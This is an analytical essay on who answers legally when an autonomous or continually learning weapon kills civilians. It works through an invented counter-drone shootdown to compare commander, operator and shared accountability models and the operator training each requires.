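Most AI systems stop learning before they are tested and used. A weapon with *continual learning* would keep changing as it collected data in the field. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, argues that testing such a weapon establishes much less, because a certificate describes only how it behaved when tested. An enemy could also use camouflage and electronic warfare to teach it the wrong lessons.

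Areej imagines a weapon that has adapted to new battlefield data, mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military target and attacks it. Responsibility would be hard to assign among the commander who authorised the weapon, the operator who activated it, the developer, the engineers who trained the model, and the authority that certified it. The operator would have a particularly good defence, because his training could only have covered how the weapon behaved before it changed.

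The original mistake might also be hard to find. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, from the US National Defense University, warns that AI systems can reinforce their own assumptions and pass errors on, which can obscure who was responsible for an action. Suppose a weapon mislabels a bus as a troop carrier, attacks it, records the destruction of a troop carrier, and then learns from that record. It will be more likely to mislabel the next bus. After twenty such rounds, an investigator may be unable to tell where the error began.

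So far this is a prediction. Areej describes two incidents from 2026. In one, ten Ukrainian drones reportedly found and attacked Russian soldiers after losing their communications link. In the other, a Russian drone with no apparent antenna killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Both suggest that people are handing over more of the targeting process to machines, but Areej acknowledges that neither involved a weapon adapting to battlefield data.

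Blycha and colleagues reply to the claim that nobody could have foreseen what a learning system would do. In the civil law of negligence, a person has to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. The system's unpredictability is therefore part of the foreseeable risk and doesn't excuse whoever deploys it. This argument is persuasive when applied to the official who approves the weapon. If he lets it change its definition of a target during a war, he knows that it may eventually classify buses as targets.

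But negligence is a civil standard, and knowing in general that a weapon may go wrong is not usually enough for recklessness. The argument could more easily justify dismissing the official or making the state pay than sending anyone to prison.

Forces can also avoid much of the problem by not letting a weapon learn while it is armed. It can collect data for engineers to retrain it at a base, and then testers can try the new version and a named officer can approve it. GIGA says learning makes legal reviews before deployment meaningless, but this is true only if nobody repeats them. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) uses cyber weapons, which also evolve, as a guide to when a learning system needs a new review.

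Testing each new version of the software causes delay. If the enemy changes its jamming every week and a test takes a month, crews will always be fighting with out-of-date software, and there will be strong pressure to let the weapon adapt by itself. An officer who gives in to that pressure may be right to, but he has still made a decision that he can be asked to explain.

### What the state owes

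The state can be responsible even when no guilty individual has been identified. Under the rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible if the conduct counts as its own (*attribution*) and violates one of its obligations (*breach*). It then owes *reparation*, which means restoring what it can, paying for what it can't restore, and where necessary acknowledging the wrong or apologising.

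Attributing an act to a state is usually the easy part, because a state answers for what its armed forces do, even when they disobey orders. The Zaporizhzhia drone may have had no operator, but if Russia's forces launched it, its flight was Russia's act.

Accountability is harder to establish when no state admits to an attack. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which covers cyber operations begun by AI, separates three findings: whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Proving one does not prove the others. The first finding is technical, and investigators would need several independent clues pointing to the same state, because no single clue would be enough. They may need the same approach for drones built from commercial parts.

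The reply from state responsibility weakens because it depends on a breach, and the law of war does not forbid every accident. If the battery destroys an airliner even though the testers, the commander and the crew all did everything feasible, the state may have broken no rule and may owe nothing. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake can be a breach. State responsibility can therefore have a gap in much the same place as criminal law.

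States could close the accountability gap by agreeing to pay whenever one of their autonomous weapons kills a civilian by mistake, whether or not anyone was at fault. Many countries already make the operator of a nuclear plant pay for an accident without proof of negligence. The states with the most advanced weapons have shown little sign that they would accept such a rule.

Even a good legal claim may do little for victims. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over Flight 655 in 1989. The two governments settled in 1996, almost eight years after the shootdown. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians who died, about $250,000 each, without admitting legal liability. The families could not have brought the case themselves, because only states can sue there. The settlement ended the case before the judges decided what had happened and whether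 it was lawful.

No government pressed a case for the Kunduz families. The United States offered $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured, as gestures of sympathy, and set aside $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. The settlement over the airliner came to about forty times as much for each death. People who sue a foreign state in their own courts seldom succeed. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had to respect Germany's immunity from such claims, even over Nazi war crimes.

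The payments are a weak deterrent because they come out of public funds. The $5.7 million for the hospital equalled about five minutes of American defence spending at the time, and nobody who had skipped a check paid any of it. The payments would deter more if governments took them from the budget of the service that bought or used the weapon. Governments could also follow every payment with an inquiry, so that a settlement did not replace an explanation.

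### What operators need to know about other people's checks

Sharing accountability narrows the operator's duty. He answers for the adjustments he authorises, for watching properly, and for stopping any launch that he can and should stop, but not for the training data, the shape of the zone or the legal review. To do his part well, though, he has to know what other people have and have not checked.

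The gunship crew at Kunduz knew that lists of protected sites existed, and the staff at headquarters had access to one. Each group may have assumed that the other had checked the target against it. The crew most needed to know that nobody had, and they could not have learned this from any course on the aircraft.

The battery's operator is in a similar position when he takes over at eight in the evening. He needs to hear that the testers never tried the current software with two radars close together, that the commander last saw a flight schedule at six, and that nobody has asked about charter flights. After a five-minute briefing, he knows to doubt a sudden missile track when the neighbouring radar is on, and to consider that an unidentified aircraft might be a charter flight.

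A list of completed checks could instead lead people to miss more errors. Suppose two people independently check a target. If each catches 90 per cent of errors, together they miss one in 100. If each relaxes because of the other and catches only 60 per cent, they miss 16 in 100, which is worse than the ten that one careful person would miss. Skitka's pairs are a reason to take this risk seriously. Most of the handover time should therefore go to what nobody has checked.

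The operator also needs someone to ask, and a record that he asked. Otherwise he may take the blame for a missed check that was somebody else's job. If he asks headquarters about charter flights and gets no answer, headquarters is responsible for the failure to find out. But he still has to decide what to do about the next unidentified track, now knowing that it could be a charter flight.

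## One wrongful attack under each model, and the training each model requires

The accountability models are easiest to compare on a single case. The one below is invented, and so are all its numbers.

### An invented shootdown

During a war, a counter-drone system guards an air base near a coastal town. Enemy drones attack every few days. They have small propeller engines and fly low and slowly, like the two-seat aeroplane a surveyor uses to photograph the coast.

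The commander has allowed automatic mode all day. When the system classifies a track as an attack drone, it shows the operator a label, a confidence score and a countdown, then launches a missile unless he presses a stop button. The camera needs about twenty seconds to find and focus on a track, so the operator has to stop the launch to see what he is shooting at. If he sees a drone, he can launch the missile himself, at shorter range.

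At 4.10 pm the survey aircraft strays into the defended zone. The screen labels it "attack drone", with a score of 0.94, and shows a fifteen-second countdown. The operator lets the countdown run out, and the missile kills the surveyor and her pilot.

Investigators then find a test report. Months earlier, testers had flown light aircraft past the system forty times, and on twelve passes it classified them as attack drones with a score above 0.9. The programme office put this result in an annex to a long report, which it sent to every commander who had the system, but the base commander never read the annex.

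The operator had time to act. He needed perhaps four seconds to see that the track was low and slow, and one to press the button. ARI wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack. Five seconds would have been just enough for an operator who already knew what to look for. But the proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems, which might well include a counter-drone system.

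### What a score of 0.94 was worth

An operator who takes the score at face value thinks there is a 6 per cent chance that he is about to kill civilians. The test result implies a higher chance. Suppose that a light aircraft is as likely as a drone to enter the zone that afternoon, and that the system gives every drone a high score. For every 100 drones it raises 100 correct alarms, and for every 100 light aircraft it raises 30 false ones. About 23 per cent of its alarms (30 of 130) are therefore false.

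The difference is large enough to change what he should do. Suppose stopping to look gives a real drone an extra one-in-ten chance of getting through, and a drone that gets through kills three people on average. Stopping to look when the target is a real drone then causes 0.3 more deaths on average, while letting the missile hit the survey aircraft kills two people.

If the chance of a drone is 94 per cent, the expected loss is 0.28 lives from stopping and 0.12 from firing, so he should let the missile go. If the chance is 77 per cent, the expected loss is 0.23 lives from stopping and 0.46 from firing, so he should stop and look. The two expected losses are equal at about 87 per cent.

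Nobody can do this calculation during a countdown, but somebody could do it beforehand and turn it into a rule that, by day, operators stop and look at anything low and slow, whatever its score. An operator who has learned that rule will decide differently when shown the same screen. The calculation doesn't replace the legal duty to take feasible steps to verify a target.

### What each model makes of the bare facts

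Under the commander model, the base commander answers for both deaths. He allowed automatic mode where light aircraft might fly, and he did not read a report in his own files. His superiors could remove him for that. A war crime is unlikely, because he didn't know about the fault. Bo notes that accidents with military AI fall outside the definitions of war crimes when the people involved had no intent or knowledge.

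Under the operator model, it is not yet clear who answers for the attack. The operator had time and a working button, but that does not establish what he knew about the score.

Under the shared model, the programme office answers for burying the test result, and the commander answers for the zone and the unread report. The state should compensate the families because reading its own test report was a feasible precaution. The operator's responsibility again depends on what he knew.

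### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose first that nobody had taught the operator about the fault. His course covered the button and the camera but not light aircraft. He made an honest mistake, so he owes the inquiry an explanation but is not to blame. The commander seems more at fault, because he let the operator use automatic mode without passing on the warning he had in his office.

Suppose the operator's course did cover the fault, and he passed a test on it in March. At 4.10 he remembers the rule about low, slow tracks but ignores it, because every alarm that week has been a real drone. He has neglected a duty he knew about, and if he realised that this track might be an aircraft, he may have been reckless. The commander still answers for the zone and the unread report, even though the operator was well trained. His superiors should also ask whether other crews had been skipping the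 check, and for how long.

In another version, the operator notices light aircraft along the coast at noon. He tells the commander that the score is unreliable for these aircraft and asks for semi-automatic mode. The commander refuses and orders him not to stop any launch with a score above 0.9. The warning is evidence that the commander knowingly risked civilian lives. This is the strongest criminal case of the four, at least where recklessness is enough for a conviction. The operator bears little responsibility, since the order kept him from finding out what the track was. The order would not excuse him if he could already see that the target was civilian.

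Commanders may be under pressure to overrule such warnings. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that a Pentagon memo of 5 November tells officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone systems as a "risk of inaction". The memo covers requests for permission, not an operator's decision to stop a launch. Still, if superiors count refusals and nobody counts warnings, a commander has a reason to keep the system firing. Forces could log operators' warnings too.

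Finally, suppose the fault is new. Version 5 of the software was reliable with light aircraft, and the operator's course correctly said so. The forty test passes used version 6, which technicians installed on Monday without anyone briefing the crews. The operator trusted the score because of his training, so he was worse prepared than if he had been taught nothing about light aircraft. Most of the blame belongs to whoever released version 6 without a briefing, and to the commander if he knew about the update and kept automatic mode on.

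| What happened | Commander model | Operator model | Shared model | What training changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody taught the operator about the fault | The commander, for leaving automatic mode to an unprepared operator | The operator explains himself but is not at fault | The programme office for burying the result; the commander for the zone and the unread report | The lack of it excuses the operator |
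| The operator learned about the fault and ignored it | The commander, for the zone, the unread report and any lax supervision | The operator, for skipping a check he knew he had to make | The programme office and commander as above, and the operator for the skipped check | It turned an honest mistake into a breach of duty |
| The operator warned the commander, who overruled him | The commander, for rejecting a specific warning | The operator has little to answer for, unless he could see that the target was civilian | Mainly the commander; the programme office for its part | It allowed the operator to give the warning, which removed the commander's excuse |
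| Technicians updated the software and nobody retrained the operator | The commander, for keeping automatic mode on after the update | The operator is not at fault, unless he knew he needed a briefing first | Whoever released the update without a briefing, the programme office and the commander | Out-of-date training misled the operator |

### Training operators to warn the commander

Under the commander model, the commander answers for things he cannot see himself, so he needs operators who will tell him about the system's limits and faults. Their course should teach them what to report, such as a high score on the wrong kind of target, a sensor feed that drops out, or odd behaviour after an update. They should also practise reporting these problems to a busy senior officer who does not want to hear about them.

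Two of the procedures The Cove proposes would make these warnings routine. The first is a spoken confidence check, which covers the recommendation, score, model and data flag. The second is the data flag itself, a *bias flag* that marks a target when the unit has reason to doubt the data behind the recommendation, for instance because the data came from a partner country. The flag does not stop the strike, but it changes what the unit has to write down and can trigger a review afterwards.

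These procedures would need changes for the invented base. The Cove designed the spoken check for a commander with ninety seconds, and all four items could take ten of the operator's fifteen seconds. The article suggests a shorter version for urgent cases. Moving half of the check to the start of the shift might work better, because the model and the flag stay the same between alarms. If the operator says at eight in the morning, "We're on version 6, installed on Monday, and nobody has briefed us," the commander has all day to act on it. In automatic mode, the system may fire before anyone reads a flag, so a flag should switch the system out of that mode.

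Commanders need training to receive these warnings. Filler worries that leaders will use confidence scores as "moral insulation", so that an attack feels technically authorised and no longer like their own decision. The invented order not to stop anything scored above 0.9 is a good example. A commander should learn what the score measures and which tests it came from before basing an order on it.

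He and his staff also have to turn warnings into limits. Hurley (2026), in *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies*, writes for the planners who convert a commander's aims into rules for each mission. Hurley, an American fighter pilot, writes about the uncrewed aircraft that the Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed jets. He wants planners to decide before a mission which choices they will make themselves and which they will leave to operators, and to tell operators plainly what the machine may do. A planner might let an uncrewed aircraft supply sensor data to help identify a contact, but have people declare the contact hostile and give permission to fire.

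At the invented base, a planner could allow automatic mode at night, when the survey aircraft does not fly, and require an operator to approve each launch during the day. He would think of this only if he knew about the forty test passes, so planners have to learn about the system's faults too.

### What an operator has to be able to do, and to prove

The operator model requires more of the operator's own training, because he answers for the shootdown himself. Blaming him for it is fair only if he knew about the fault and had practised stopping a launch, and investigators need a record of both.

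A signature on an attendance sheet is poor evidence that he knew. An examiner could instead show him twenty recorded tracks, some of them light aircraft with high scores, and see which launches he stops.

Operators also need to practise stopping an attack. Hurley wants them to rehearse their control over a system until it becomes a habit that survives the stress of combat. For example, if an uncrewed aircraft loses sight of its target during an attack, the operator may have to confirm that the aircraft has found the same target again before it continues. In a 2024 report to Congress, Air Force officials described plans to do the training for these aircraft virtually and save on maintenance. Hurley objects to these plans. He thinks simulators are necessary but cannot reproduce all the friction and odd behaviour of live flight.

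He is probably right, though he offers arguments and no comparison of results. Simulators, though, let an instructor send thirty civilian aircraft at a trainee in one afternoon without endangering anyone. It makes sense to practise stopping in a simulator and to use live exercises to learn how the system behaves with real weather, clutter and radio trouble.

Directive 3000.09 (DoD, 2023) requires the department to establish training, doctrine and procedures for each system. The main American school for counter-drone weapons is the Joint Counter-small Unmanned Aircraft Systems University at Fort Sill, Oklahoma. According to the Department of War, as DoD now calls itself, about thirty experts run three courses there, on operating the equipment, planning, and protecting bases. The courses last one to three weeks.

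Trainees on the operator's course learn to use the Smart Shooter, a sight that controls when a weapon fires. The course's supervisor told the Department of War that the weapon does not fire immediately when a soldier pulls the trigger, because the sight "calculates, and then it shoots when it's ready to shoot". A soldier used to ordinary rifles has to unlearn the idea that pulling the trigger ends the decision. He should practise watching for changes between the trigger pull and the shot, and know how to call off the shot.

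Leaders get less training time. The U.S. Army's *Fort Sill garrison leaders sharpen drone defense skills at counter-UAS course* describes a two-and-a-half-day version of the base-protection course for the people who run Fort Sill. That may be enough if they spend it learning what the equipment can't do and when to restrict it. The U.S. Army's *Counter-drone training in Europe equips US forces for evolving threats* reports that American forces in Europe also have an operator course, and that in February 2026 the Air Force was considering opening it to the other services.

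The U.S. Army is also creating a skill code, C7, to record that a warrant officer is qualified to protect bases against small drones. Warrant officers will be able to hold it from October 2027, and the only qualification the Army lists is completing the operator course at Fort Sill.

After a shootdown, such a code would help investigators confirm that the operator had passed a course. It would help them more if his file also gave the software version he trained on and the faults he met in the test. An entry reading "Passed, October 2027" would not show whether he ever learned about light aircraft and version 6. A detailed record also protects the operator, because his superiors will find it hard to claim he knew about a fault that isn't in it.

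### Knowing what other people have checked

Under the shared model, the operator also has to know where other people's work stops. At the invented base, the testers found the fault, but the programme office reported it badly, and the report stayed in the commander's files without reaching the operator. An instructor can train for this by leaving something out of a handover, such as a recent update, and seeing whether the incoming operator asks about it.

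The units that use a system must also check it themselves. The fullest version of these checks is Peter Margulies's *dynamic diligence*, from 2017. As West describes it, the unit monitors the system, stands ready to shut it down, adapts it when conditions change, and limits how long it runs, over what area and on what scale. The unit also keeps the system's data up to date and makes sure that nobody has corrupted them. Operators regularly test whether the system stays within its set limits, and the unit reviews its performance after each action. Margulies adds that people must be able to see why the system picked a target, or the tests and reviews will not mean much.

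The regular tests might have saved the survey aircraft by letting the crew find the fault in a morning. Suppose a friendly pilot flies a light aircraft past the base with the launcher disconnected, while the operators note the label and score the system gives it. If the system gets 30 per cent of such passes wrong, the chance of exposing the fault is 83 per cent with five passes and 97 per cent with ten.

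Ten passes without a mistake would not rule out a high error rate. A system that gets a quarter of passes wrong would still complete ten without a mistake about one time in eighteen. To be fairly sure that the error rate is below 1 per cent, someone would have to fly about 300 passes without a mistake, and no base has time for that. Operators can catch gross faults this way, but they depend on the testers to find rare ones, so they need to know what the testers tried.

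The after-action reviews work better if units share them, and The Cove recommends that a higher headquarters collect the records. If twenty bases each have one near miss with a light aircraft, each crew may blame bad luck, but an officer who reads all twenty reports will see a fault.

Operators should not assume that somebody else is monitoring the system. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress. The office asked officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and officials for three of them did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which makes this less alarming, but the Pentagon division that helps teach its guidelines on responsible AI had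 filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

INSS argues that passive monitoring is not enough for supervised systems and that a person should have to step in at set points. At the invented base, the system could hold its fire on low, slow tracks by day until the operator had looked at the camera picture. This is mainly a design change, but crews would have to train with it. Unless some of the pictures in exercises show crewed aircraft, an operator who sees thirty drones in a row will soon press the button without looking.

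### What both roles must learn, and what only one must

Much of this training is the same whichever model a force adopts. The table divides it between the two roles.

| | Both | Mainly the operator | Mainly the commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Its known faults, what the score measures, and which version is running | How to check a doubtful track, and how to stop a launch | How to turn test results into limits on mode, zone and hours |
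| The law | Distinction, precautions, and what to do in cases of doubt | When to stop an attack, and which orders not to obey | Proportionality, planning, and the duty to investigate |
| Other people | How to give a warning and how to take one | What the last shift knew and left undone | Who tested the system, who approved the update, and what they left out |

Operators and commanders both need to know about the fault with light aircraft, because the commander can keep the system out of automatic mode and the operator can stop a launch. Either action would have saved the surveyor and her pilot. Operators don't need to learn how to draw a zone, and commanders rarely need to operate the console quickly.

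Existing law requires some of this teaching. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I obliges commanders, according to their level of responsibility, to make sure that the people under them know their duties under the law of war. The Cove cites this article in support of its course for officers. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but teaches its forces the law of war under its own policy.

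Article 87 covers legal duties and leaves out software faults, but an operator can't take proper precautions if he doesn't know when the score is misleading. Instructors could teach the two together by putting a low, slow track with a score of 0.94 on the screen and asking the class what they have to verify, and how, rather than reciting the rule of precautions.

The Cove article also recommends that the Australian Defence Department publish a grid of procedures covering five phases of targeting, three speeds of decision and three roles for AI, from supporting a decision to carrying out its own recommendation. The article does not propose procedures for any of the 45 combinations. Nobody could train for all 45, but a crew would need only the few that apply to its own system.

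### Requalifying after an update

Updates are likely to become more frequent. In September 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer instructed all of the department's components to deliver software continuously through automated systems and to connect operational testing to that process, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. If fixes arrive every week, crews cannot go back to Oklahoma for each one.

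How much retraining operators need after an update should depend on what has changed. For a security patch that changes nothing they see or rely on, a line in the handover is enough. If the update changes how the system labels or scores tracks, operators should be briefed on the new faults and pass a short test on recorded tracks before they supervise automatic mode again. If it changes the controls, the countdown or what happens after someone presses stop, they should practise in a simulator until they are fast again. If ten of fifty updates a year affect labels and each of those ten takes an hour of retraining, an operator would spend ten hours a year on them.

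Developers can't always tell which kind of update they have made. Retraining a model to stop it confusing birds with drones may unintentionally make it worse at recognising light aircraft. Crews should therefore take the test after any retraining, even if the release notes list only a narrow change.

Until an operator has passed, his unit can keep the old version or run the new one in semi-automatic mode. At the invented base, keeping version 5 would have prevented the shootdown. Semi-automatic mode might not have prevented it, because an operator who trusts a score of 0.94 may well approve the launch. But if the old version has a dangerous fault that the new one corrects, the unit has to hurry the briefing.

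A recent change at Fort Sill could help. According to Defense and Munitions' *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 expands counter-drone training*, the school is moving from training only individual operators to training people who return to teach their own units. A trainer on the base can brief Tuesday's shift about Monday's update. He can also pass on his misunderstandings to everyone there, so the school should send him the recorded tracks and the test with each update.

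Some updates should also prompt a new legal review. The Cove suggests one whenever developers update, retrain or replace the model behind a decision-support system. The same event could require the crew to requalify. A force may have to replace a model for reasons unrelated to its performance. The article's example is the American government's decision in February 2026 to end its contract with the AI company Anthropic, which led to a court fight. Another supplier's model will have different faults, even if the screen looks the same.

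### How to tell whether the training worked

To find out whether a course worked, trainers can bring operators back to the simulator a few months later and give them a mix of real threats and civilian aircraft, without telling them which faults to expect. The number of people who finish the course is poor evidence that it worked.

Suppose a crew faces 90 drones and ten light aircraft, all with high scores. Before the course, its operators stopped the launch against four of the aircraft and three of the drones. After it, they stop the launch against nine aircraft and five drones. Under the earlier assumptions, sparing five more aircraft saves ten lives and sparing two more drones loses 0.6 of a life, so the course was well worth it.

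A different course might frighten them into stopping every launch. They would then spare all ten civilian aircraft, six more than before, which would save twelve lives and earn full marks from an examiner who counted only those aircraft. But they would also stop launches against 87 more drones, and about 26 more people would die as a result, so the base would have been safer without the course.

Warnings are harder to score. Instructors could freeze the civilian flight feed during an exercise and time how long the warning takes to reach the commander. If it reaches him within two minutes and he leaves the system in automatic mode, he needs more training, rather than the operators. Instructors should not worry if operators report more faults in the months after a course, since this may only mean that they have learned to recognise them.
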